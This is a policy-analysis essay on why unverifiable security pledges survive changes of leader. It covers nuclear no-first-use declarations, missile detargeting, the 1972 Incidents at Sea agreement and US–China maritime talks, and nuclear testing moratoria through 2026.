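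Singh's words fit both readings. But a no-first-use pledge is about how a state will act in a future crisis, so a minister who vouches only for the past and present has withdrawn most of it. However, Singh was only one minister, and the 2003 text stayed in place. The Arms Control Association's *India Considers No-First-Use Changes* (2019) notes that a revision would not have been India's first.

Singh spoke days after India revoked Kashmir's special status, which provoked Pakistani warnings of nuclear war, according to The Strategist's *Is India still committed to its no-first-use nuclear policy?* (2019). Pakistan, which has smaller conventional forces than India, rejects no-first-use for itself. As in Europe, the side that expects to win a conventional war makes the promise and the side that fears losing one refuses. China fits this pattern less well, because it made its promise when it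 was far weaker than either superpower.

### The American refusal

When reporters asked Clinton about no-first-use during a 1998 visit to China, he said "we have not changed our position". No president since has changed it. Barack Obama and Joe Biden were both interested in a no-first-use pledge, but some allies objected. Zhao recounts that Japan feared an unconditional American pledge might embolden China to attack with conventional forces. That fear makes sense only if Beijing would believe the American pledge, and Washington puts less trust in China's.

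Biden also wanted a weaker formula, "sole purpose", under which the United States would keep nuclear weapons only to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, respond to one. His administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's formal statement of nuclear policy, left it out. A Pentagon official gave an assurance that Biden still hoped to adopt it later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *nuclear policy* page.

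Donald Trump's second administration has kept the policy of his first, so the US refusal to pledge no first use has survived another change of president. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal review because the earlier declaratory policy "was very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. Under that policy, from 2018, the United States would consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances, which could include a significant non-nuclear strategic attack. The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review". The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that Colby wants the review to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy an enemy's weapons before they land. He has also said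 that declaratory policy will stay the same while the armed forces plan for more tactical nuclear weapons, according to the association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*.

American presidents have been more willing to make a narrower promise, called a negative security assurance, not to use nuclear weapons against states that do not have them. At a special session in 1978, the UN General Assembly urged the nuclear powers to work towards such guarantees, according to China's *无核安保问题* (2024). Jimmy Carter's administration gave one to non-nuclear members of the NPT that year. Bill Clinton renewed it in 1995, and Obama, Trump and Biden each restated it in a posture review. It still stands in 2026 because Colby has adopted the 2018 declaratory policy, which includes it.

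The promise lasted partly because governments kept rewriting its exceptions. Carter's version excluded any state that attacked the United States or its allies alongside a nuclear power, which in practice meant the Soviet Union's allies. In 2010 Obama removed that exclusion and limited the promise to states that comply with the NPT. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Less Ambiguous*, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that "all options are on the table" for countries such as Iran and North Korea.

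The assurance also restricts presidents little, since none has had much reason to threaten Brazil or Kenya with nuclear weapons. Russia similarly gave up no-first-use, which limited its war plans, but kept its assurances to non-nuclear states, which hardly did. When Grachev abandoned no-first-use, he exempted NPT members in the same announcement. *Putin Signs New Military Doctrine, Fleshing Out Security Concept* (Bleek, 2000) reports that Vladimir Putin's 2000 doctrine reaffirmed the assurances while apparently lowering the threshold for nuclear use.

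### What analysts look at when they cannot inspect a promise

No inspector could verify a no-first-use pledge, because a missile that can strike second can also strike first. Even after a government had kept the pledge for sixty years, a single wartime decision by a few people could break it within an hour, and the breach would become visible only when the warhead exploded.

Analysts therefore look for signs that a state is preparing to use nuclear weapons first. Cheng uses five such signs for China, and two of them, warhead storage and alert levels, have changed in ways that would worry a sceptic of its pledge.

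| Sign | What would cast doubt on the pledge | China's record |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead storage | Warheads sit on missiles in peacetime | Most are in storage, but a few dozen may be on missiles |
| Alert level | Units stand ready to fire | Some units take turns on high alert |
| Launch exercises | Crews practise firing before any nuclear attack | Crews practise on the assumption that the enemy has already struck |
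| Official wording | The pledge disappears from policy papers | Missing in 2013, restated since |
| Expert debate | Calls to drop the pledge grow | A persistent minority wants to drop it |

Storing warheads apart from missiles used to be the most reassuring sign that China would keep its no-first-use pledge. A state that only intends to retaliate has less need to keep warheads on its missiles, and fitting them takes time, during which an enemy might notice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had fitted about 24 warheads. Kristensen (2026) put the figure at about 34 in January 2026, with considerable uncertainty because it is partly based on what American officials suggest in private about submarines on patrol. China's missile force also conducts monthly high-alert duties and rotates battalions into ready-to-launch status, according to the Center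 for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

A newer sign is launch-on-warning, or firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. Chinese writers call it "early warning counterstrike", and Cheng thinks China is probably adopting it. China has large ground radars and, analysts believe, three early-warning satellites. According to a Pentagon report summarised in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026), China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024.

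A Chinese official could fairly say that a missile fired on warning is a second strike, since the enemy has already launched, but the warning might be false. Cheng cites an estimate that China's leaders would have only a couple of minutes to decide. If a radar fault led them to fire, they would use nuclear weapons first while believing they were keeping Mao's promise.

### Does China's build-up discredit its pledge?

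The Pentagon estimated that China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024, and it projects 1,000 by 2030. According to its latest report, China has put missiles in about 100 of the silos in fields that analysts discovered in 2021. Many American officials think these numbers don't fit a country that only means to retaliate. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said he could drive a truck through the no-first-use policy. Frank Kendall, then air force secretary, said that China was acquiring a de facto first-strike capability. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026), a hawkish reading, quotes a later commander's remark that China had outpaced every previous American estimate.

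Doubters also cite a 2004 textbook for China's missile force, which lists situations that might justify "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", including conventional attacks on nuclear plants or major cities and threats to the regime. Cheng reads the passage as permission for nuclear threats rather than nuclear strikes, because the book also reaffirms no-first-use. Others think it may be a bluff to deter conventional attack. *Nuclear Arsenal of China* quotes the Pentagon's judgement that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the regime's survival.

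Chinese officials reject all this. In June 2026 defence ministry spokesman Chen Xi said that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and never joins arms races, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026).

The stronger defence is that a country that will only strike second needs enough weapons for some to survive a first strike and get past missile defences, so better American sensors, missiles and interceptors increase the number it needs. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals, answered Kendall that one could say any nuclear state has a first-strike capability. The Pentagon has found that China's warhead production slowed in 2024. Cheng describes a Chinese graduate student's analysis, which found that American defences would stop most of a Chinese first strike, so going first would gain China little.

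Warhead numbers can't settle the argument, because both sides' explanations predict more of them. Exercises would be better evidence. If China's crews began to practise launches in scenarios with no prior enemy nuclear strike, the defence would be hard to sustain, but Cheng found no evidence of that. Low-yield warheads, which the Pentagon alleges China wants, are harder to interpret, because they would suit both limited first use in a war over Taiwan and a proportionate reply to American low-yield weapons.

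The build-up gives China a larger and more varied force, with options that Mao never had. Xi or a successor may therefore be the first Chinese leader who must give up some of those options to keep the pledge. Some Chinese critics already complain that no-first-use would leave the country too passive in a war over Taiwan, though Cheng judges that they remain a minority.

The United States plans for the possibility that China will break its pledge. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) describes deterring Chinese first use as the main American nuclear objective towards China. Strategists expect Beijing to threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war. This doesn't prove that they think the pledge is a lie, since a planner who gave it a 95% chance of holding would still prepare for the other 5% because the consequences of being wrong would be so severe. The pledge could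 still matter in a crisis, for instance to an officer deciding whether an odd radar track is an attack. But the United States has not forgone any weapon or plan because of it, as it might have if it had believed the promise.

### Missiles aimed at the ocean

Detargeting pledges are even harder to check. In January 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries, and the change took effect on 30 May. Most American missile types then carried no target data. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its guidance aligned, so crews pointed it at areas of ocean, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Crews could restore the real targets in seconds to minutes. The Moscow Times reported that neither side had let outside observers confirm the new settings.

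The agreement was useful because a missile launched by accident would fall in the sea, and this benefit didn't depend on trusting how either side would behave in a crisis. Storing warheads apart from missiles would have done more, because it also delays a deliberate launch.

China and the United States made a similar promise in June 1998, not to aim missiles at each other. Beijing had wanted to link it to an American no-first-use pledge, but Clinton refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. Ten days after the announcement, the Pentagon told reporters that nobody had worked out any details and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*. The promise therefore required no change in American targeting.

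The promise not to target one another with nuclear weapons outlived the leaders who made it. All five recognised nuclear powers made a joint version in May 2000, and Biden, Xi, Putin, Emmanuel Macron and Boris Johnson restated it in January 2022, as Chinese diplomats noted in China's *互不首先使用核武器倡议* (2024). The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) still lists the 1994, 1998 and 2000 declarations. In April 2026 Sun asked the five to keep implementing the 2022 statement and to refrain from targeting any country. Less than two months after the 2022 statement, Putin had invaded Ukraine and put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. Other governments could see the invasion and hear the order, but could not learn where the missiles were pointing.

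## Why has the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement lasted?

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement is binding under international law, although writers often mention it alongside no-first-use and other declarations. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and it took effect the same day, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. In American law it is an executive agreement, so President Richard Nixon did not need the Senate's consent.

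The agreement resembles an unverifiable pledge in some ways, because it provides for no inspections and compliance depends on what individual captains and pilots decide in a few seconds. Neither government has withdrawn, although since 1972 the American presidency has changed hands ten times and Moscow has had five new rulers, not counting Medvedev.

The agreement renews itself every three years unless one side gives six months' notice, which makes leaving harder than staying. If neither side gave notice, it renewed for the eighteenth time in May 2026. Unlike a declaration, which can lapse because a new leader forgets to repeat it, the agreement continues if a new leader forgets about it.

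### How two navies came to write rules

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews shadowed each other at close range and took risks to intimidate the other side. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes low passes over ships, deliberate bumping (sailors call it "shouldering") and mock attacks. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber making close passes at the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's whole crew.

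Washington had proposed talks that March, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. They met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Smith says in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that two nine-day sessions were enough because naval staffs handled the talks as a practical matter and kept them out of politics.

The main dispute was over distance. The Soviet side wanted a fixed minimum separation between ships and aircraft, while the US Navy wanted general rules of conduct. Moscow gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. They have never settled it, as the historian Richard Moss recounts in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. A fixed distance would have made breaches easier to prove, but it would also have pushed American surveillance ships and aircraft away from what they were watching.

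John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who had built up the Soviet fleet, signed the agreement during Nixon's summit with Brezhnev. It got little attention because the two governments signed nearly a dozen agreements that week, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Senate approved that treaty, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

### What the rules require

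Ships must keep well clear of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations, according to the text that Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, summarises. The Federation of American Scientists lists the other main duties:

- Surveillance ships stay at a safe distance from the vessels they are watching.
- Ships use recognised international signals when they manoeuvre near each other, and warn when submarines are exercising nearby.
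- Ships do not simulate attacks on the other side, launch objects towards its ships or light up their bridges.
- Pilots approach with caution, and do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The ban on simulated attacks matters most in a crisis. A captain who sees a bomber on an attack run has very little time to decide whether the attack is real. American rules of engagement require commanders to defend their ships against a show of hostile intent, and Moss asks when a fast, low pass counts as one.

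The navies report incidents to each other through the naval attachés at their embassies. They also agreed to meet every year to review how the rules were working. The first meeting led to a protocol in May 1973 that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

### Did the rules make the sea safer?

Pedrozo reports that two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from one hundred a year to forty. The figures come from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and Pedrozo does not explain what counted as an incident or who counted them.

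Even an accurate count could not show that the agreement caused the drop in incidents. American forces were leaving Vietnam, and that war had been one reason the two fleets kept meeting. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also warmer than in 1968. But the agreement may have reduced incidents by more than the recorded drop, because it gave each navy a reason to log them carefully to raise at the next review, which would push the count up.

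The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours is a better test because it brought the fleets closer together. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. Pedrozo says no serious incident occurred between the two navies and gives the agreement part of the credit.

John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He had an interest in praising an agreement his own service ran, but the Reagan administration had little reason to flatter Moscow.

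### Crises tested it more than new leaders did

The most serious American attempt to put off a review came under Jimmy Carter. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the USS Harlan County went to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and the Americans complained of six Soviet violations in eight days and then of two more incidents. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, then considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already thought about delaying it or moving it to a neutral city because of Afghanistan.

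M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against delaying the annual review. He warned that the Soviet side could claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that it had to be renegotiated. He also argued that the review was the place to seek redress for what had happened to the Harlan County. His argument prevailed, and the American delegation went to Moscow. A voluntary yearly meeting would have been much easier to postpone, because nobody could have called the delay a breach.

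The Americans showed their displeasure by refusing the more lavish hospitality. Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Reagan took office in January 1981 and continued both the reviews and the cool treatment of Soviet visitors. The visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. Yet Winkler describes the talks of 1981 to 1983 as cordial, and Lehman told reporters in 1983 that they got results. He said that when the Americans used a review to raise a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The US Navy changed how its aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers after the Soviet side complained.

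In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer, and the quarrel over the killing disrupted that year's meeting. Neither country had renounced the rules, and Lehman made his remark about the lower number of incidents that same year. Habits that crews had learned over thirteen years could probably survive at least a short gap in the meetings.

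In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships Yorktown and Caron off Crimea. Pedrozo lists the collision among the agreement's problems. But the agreement covers the high seas, and the collision happened in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The American ships were there to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass through. The governments settled the legal question in September 1989 with a joint statement that all ships, including warships, may make innocent passage through territorial seas without prior notice or permission.

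In the same year they extended the idea beyond the sea. Their agreement on dangerous military activities, which took effect on 1 January 1990 (United Nations, 1990), covers soldiers, aircraft and ships operating near each other in peacetime. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, it addresses accidental entry into the other side's territory, harmful interference with its command networks, and disruption in zones that both sides have marked for special caution. Both this agreement and the 1972 one were still in force in January 2020.

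Both agreements therefore outlived the Soviet Union, with Russia taking its place. The navies were on good enough terms in 2012 to mark the fortieth anniversary in Washington with vodka. The reviews were not always annual, since Moss mentions breaks of several years.

Congress restricted military cooperation with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but the U.S. and Russian navies still met in Moscow in June 2016, according to the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. After Donald Trump replaced Barack Obama, they met in Newport in 2017, in Moscow in July 2018, and in Washington a year later, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

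By then the reviews were doing less to change behaviour. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. The navies met less than two months later. In February 2017 a Russian jet passed within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defence committee of Russia's parliament, blamed the lack of specified distances in the text, the same objection that Soviet negotiators had raised in 1971.

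### Do the navies still meet?

The last review on clear public record took place in 2021. The U.S. Navy said that the pandemic had prevented one in 2020. It is uncertain whether the navies have held any since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. If they have, neither has publicized them as much as the earlier meetings.

Contact between the American and Russian armed forces was generally poor. In February 2026, officials from the two countries agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore a high-level military channel suspended since autumn 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). That channel is separate from the naval reviews, so restoring it does not show that the reviews have resumed.

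Twelve NATO members, including the United States and Norway, signed agreements of this kind with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. In September 2026 Vedomosti, a Russian newspaper, reported that Norway planned to hold consultations with Russia before the end of the year. Days later the Russian embassy in Oslo told RIA Novosti that it had received no proposal.

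Denmark never signed an incidents-at-sea agreement with Moscow. In October 2026 Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, quoted the Russian embassy in Copenhagen as saying that Denmark had refused to discuss one. The embassy complained of three dangerous approaches by Danish forces in little more than a year, including a helicopter that came within 10 metres of a Russian ship. In September 2026 a Russian corvette fired two red flares towards another Danish helicopter. These are Russian accounts, and Russia has an interest in presenting itself as the side that wants rules. Still, in the fifth year of the war in Ukraine, Moscow was citing its agreements with NATO members as valid.

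The 1972 agreement is still legally in force, and there is no sign that either side has renounced it. But its yearly meetings may have ended, and Russian pilots were breaking its rules before public reports of the meetings stopped.

### Why similar rules worked less well with China

Washington and Beijing built their version in the opposite order. Their 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement set up regular talks on safety at sea, but they did not agree on rules for ships and aircraft until 2014.

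| Instrument | Binding? | Content | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 US–Soviet agreement | Yes | Rules and a yearly review | No fixed distances |
| 1998 US–China agreement | Yes | Regular talks | No rules for encounters |
| 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, among 21 countries | No | Signals and safe conduct | Leaves out coastguards |
| 2014 US–China memorandum on air and sea encounters | Generally read as non-binding | Rules of behaviour, which the 1998 talks review | Covers military ships and aircraft only |

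In April 2001, three years after the 1998 agreement, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the crew for eleven days. The two militaries discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam that September.

In 2012 Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who had worked on the 1998 negotiations as a Pentagon official, argued that copying the 1972 agreement would be a mistake. One reason he gave was that equal treatment would flatter a Chinese navy that had no aircraft carriers and little global reach. That reason is weaker now that China has commissioned three carriers.

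Pedrozo's legal argument is stronger. The Soviet Union had a worldwide fleet and wanted freedom of navigation as much as the United States did. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, where a state controls fishing and other resources. The United States rejects that claim. Rules for how ships pass each other are of limited use if one side thinks the other's ship shouldn't be there. He predicted that China would use negotiations to demand minimum distances and then try to push American surveillance out altogether.

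The United States and China also gain unequally from safe encounters. American ships and aircraft collect intelligence off China's coast far more often than Chinese ones do off California. Beijing wants to stop this surveillance, and dangerous intercepts make it riskier. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies shadowed each other, so both gained from safer encounters.

Many of the vessels involved in encounters between China and the United States fall outside naval rules. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship Impeccable. One was a naval intelligence ship and two belonged to civilian agencies. The other two, commercial cargo ships, tried to snag the Impeccable's towed cable and stopped in its path. Two months later Chinese fishing boats came within ninety feet of another American surveillance ship. An agreement between navies would have covered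 neither the cargo ships nor the fishing boats, and the 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea still leaves out coastguards.

China has also cancelled talks to show anger, as it did with the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Neither country had changed leaders. The following June, a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. *US, Chinese warships' near miss hints at troubled diplomatic waters* (Oyen, 2023) linked the incident to poor relations. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese air intercepts in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The count began about a year before China cancelled the talks, so the cancellation cannot explain all of the increase.

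Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024 and continued after Trump replaced Biden. At their 2025 annual session, held in Hawaii in November, the two militaries reviewed typical encounters at sea and in the air (CGTN, 2025). *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a working group met in Hawaii in late May 2026. The annual session followed in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

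Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on an agenda for 2027. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) said only that they had exchanged ideas about it. Both said the meeting was meant to carry out the consensus of the two heads of state. By that description, the talks depend on the leaders getting along, a dependence that Cifrino's argument had prevented in 1980.

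In November 2026 the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the two countries were negotiating a new memorandum on preventing military incidents, and that disagreements inside the American administration were delaying it.

### Which explanation fits both cases?

The 1972 agreement meets nearly all six conditions for survival, so its record alone can't show which ones mattered, though the comparison with China helps a little.

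The first explanation people usually give is that breaches are visible. Visibility probably matters more for the agreement's survival than for each pilot's conduct, because neither government has to guard against secret cheating. The crew of the other ship sees a breach as it happens and can film it, and Moss points out that cameras, radar and GPS make violations much easier to document than they were in 1972. However, visibility does not deter pilots who want to be seen. Chinese intercepts are just as visible, and so were the Russian passes over the Donald Cook.

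The reviews got through the early 1980s because the navies ran them. The officers who negotiated the rules had a professional interest in keeping them, and Pedrozo adds that the agreement raised the Soviet navy's prestige by giving it a relationship with its American counterpart that the Soviet army lacked. But officers can't protect such meetings from their own governments forever. Politicians disrupted the 1985 review, and Chinese officers did not save their equivalent meeting in 2022.

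Mutual benefit better explains the difference between the cases. The American and Soviet fleets both operated around the world, often within sight of each other, and a collision could kill sailors on either side. China's navy now sails further from home than it did in 2012, so its interest in safe encounters may grow, as the Soviet navy's did. Mutual benefit also fits Russia's worse conduct after 2014, when it seems to have wanted American ships to feel unwelcome in the Baltic and Black Seas.

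New leaders also gave up little by keeping the agreement, because it restricts how crews behave but not the size or weapons of either fleet. Lehman could therefore praise it in 1983 while campaigning for a 600-ship navy.

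## What happened to unilateral moratoria when governments changed?

Since 1990, power has changed hands twelve times in the United States, Russia, China and India during a pause in nuclear testing. None of the new leaders has openly set off a nuclear explosion, even though a unilateral moratorium should be the easiest kind of pledge for a new leader to drop. The government that declared it can usually end it at once without breaking any law, whereas the 1972 naval agreement has two signatories and renews itself. Most of the moratoria that collapsed did so under the leader who had declared them.

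### Khrushchev, Kennedy and Gorbachev

In March 1958, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev's government announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they were about to begin, and the Soviet Union resumed in September. Talks on a test ban opened in Geneva at the end of October, and by early November all three countries had stopped testing. No written agreement bound any of them. In December 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume and promised only to give notice first.

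John F. Kennedy inherited the pause in January 1961 and kept it, although his military chiefs wanted to test. Khrushchev ended it later that year, when the Geneva talks were stuck, Berlin was in crisis, and France, an American ally, had begun testing in 1960. Moscow announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, then exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than fifty others over about two months, including the largest ever, at roughly 50 megatons. A programme of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started while their government was still observing the pause. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but atmospheric testing only in April 1962.

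Scientists at Los Alamos also worked in secret during the testing pause, running about three dozen experiments in which fissile material briefly sustained a chain reaction, releasing less energy than half a pound of TNT. The United States did not count these as nuclear tests, but they would breach the standard it applies today.

Mikhail Gorbachev declared the next Soviet pause in nuclear testing in the summer of 1985, a few months after taking power. It began on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and he extended it several times. Ronald Reagan declined to join, and the United States carried out roughly twenty tests during the pause. Gorbachev warned that he would resume testing after the first American test of 1987, which came on 3 February. The Soviet Union tested again on 26 February.

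Unlike Gorbachev's moratorium, the 1958–61 pause in nuclear testing was reciprocal. Both stopped tests that weapons designers badly wanted, and neither was written into law. Gorbachev's did lead to a little monitoring in 1986, when his government let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site, which no Soviet leader had allowed before.

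### The pause that began in 1990

The Soviet Union set off its last nuclear explosion in October 1990. Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium a year later, and Boris Yeltsin, who replaced him within three months, extended it. In the United States, Congress initiated the moratorium through a spending bill that George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992 despite objecting to its testing clause. The bill halted tests for nine months, then allowed at most fifteen over about three years, mainly to check safety, and prohibited testing after September 1996 unless another country tested.

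Crews in Nevada had almost finished preparing a joint American–British test called Icecap when the moratorium law stopped them. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) includes a photograph of its tower, still standing beside the crater of the last American test. Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 and never conducted the tests that the law allowed him. In 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Ratification needed 67 in favour.

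By then American law also no longer required the pause, because India and Pakistan's tests in May 1998 had met the 1992 law's condition for lifting its prohibition. Domestic law therefore required the pause for less than six of its 34 years. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but kept the pause. Barack Obama supported the treaty but never brought it back to a vote. Donald Trump's first administration said it would not seek ratification, and in 2020 his officials debated a test to gain leverage over Russia and China but did not hold one. Joe Biden kept the pause too.

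The American moratorium on explosive nuclear testing most likely survived changes of president because it required them to give up little. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and could study its warheads with computer simulations, lasers and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. It spends about $25 billion a year on this work. According to Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no need to resume explosive testing. The spending probably also gave the weapons laboratories a stake in the moratorium, because their largest machines exist to replace explosive tests. Contractors and military commands usually organise in favour of a weapon, but these powerful laboratories could easily accept the restraint.

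France is the clearest case of a new leader ending a moratorium. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, suspended French nuclear tests in April 1992. Jacques Chirac, a conservative, became president in May 1995 and announced within a month that tests would resume. France did not yet have simulations that could replace testing, and his scientists wanted data for a new warhead and for simulations that would let France stop testing for good. France set off six nuclear explosions in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, amid protests and boycotts, and then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and closed its test sites.

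Other countries' moratoria have also lasted through changes of government. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre on nuclear non-proliferation, notes that India and Pakistan have each kept a voluntary moratorium since 1998. In Pakistan, that period includes a military coup.

Vladimir Putin inherited Yeltsin's moratorium on nuclear testing and in 2000 signed the law ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In November 2023 he signed a law withdrawing that ratification. Russian officials said they wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. Russia remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did.

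### Trump's order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" and that the process would begin immediately. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Four days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the US tests would be what "we call non-critical explosions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025).

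Putin responded by ordering officials to prepare proposals on resuming tests, while his spokesman said that Russia remained committed to its moratorium and would test only if the United States did. China restated its moratorium and called on Washington to keep its own. That year, 168 countries voted for the UN resolution supporting the treaty, and only the United States voted against it. Washington had last opposed the annual resolution under George W. Bush.

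Wright's reassurance did not last long. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. Washington had already accused Russia of very small tests. Eleven days after DiNanno's speech, another official, Christopher Yeaw, said the United States was ready to match the alleged tests with low-yield tests of its own (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, AFP). China and Russia deny the accusations.

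Supporters of resuming tests argue that if rivals learn about their warheads from tiny chain reactions while the United States forbids itself to try, the gap in knowledge could widen over the years. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, quotes DiNanno calling this difference in behaviour a "disparity". Opponents answer that the United States already knows more than any other country. *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, an article from AFSA, the association that represents American diplomats, argues that renewed testing would bring marginal benefits and clearly harm stability. Rusten argues that China, which has far less test data, would gain more from a general return to testing than either the United States or Russia.

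Opponents of resuming nuclear tests have the stronger argument when it comes to sizeable explosions, because each country that resumed would give the others a reason to follow. The arguments are more evenly balanced for tiny experiments. China might learn nothing from an American experiment with a yield of a few pounds, but other governments would find it very hard to tell how much further Washington intended to go.

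### Why large explosions show and tiny ones do not

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that record tremors, low-frequency sound in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material, even though the treaty has never entered into force. According to a CTBTO statement (2026), the network reliably detects explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and registered every test that North Korea declared.

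The usual way to estimate the size of an underground explosion is from the tremor it causes. A common rule for a blast in hard rock is:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. For 500 tonnes the formula gives a magnitude of about 4.2, which distant stations can detect and usually distinguish from an earthquake. American officials say that the 2020 event had a magnitude of 2.75. The formula converts that to a yield of about 5 tonnes, while the officials say 10. Mines and small earthquakes produce tremors of that magnitude all the time.

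The dispute also involves decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. The cavity greatly lowers the pressure on the walls, so less energy passes into the rock. When the United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the explosion looked about seventy times smaller than it was. A 10-ton signal could therefore come from a blast of up to 700 tons, which would fit DiNanno's statement that China had prepared for tests "in the hundreds of tons". But an ordinary mine blast would produce the same signal.

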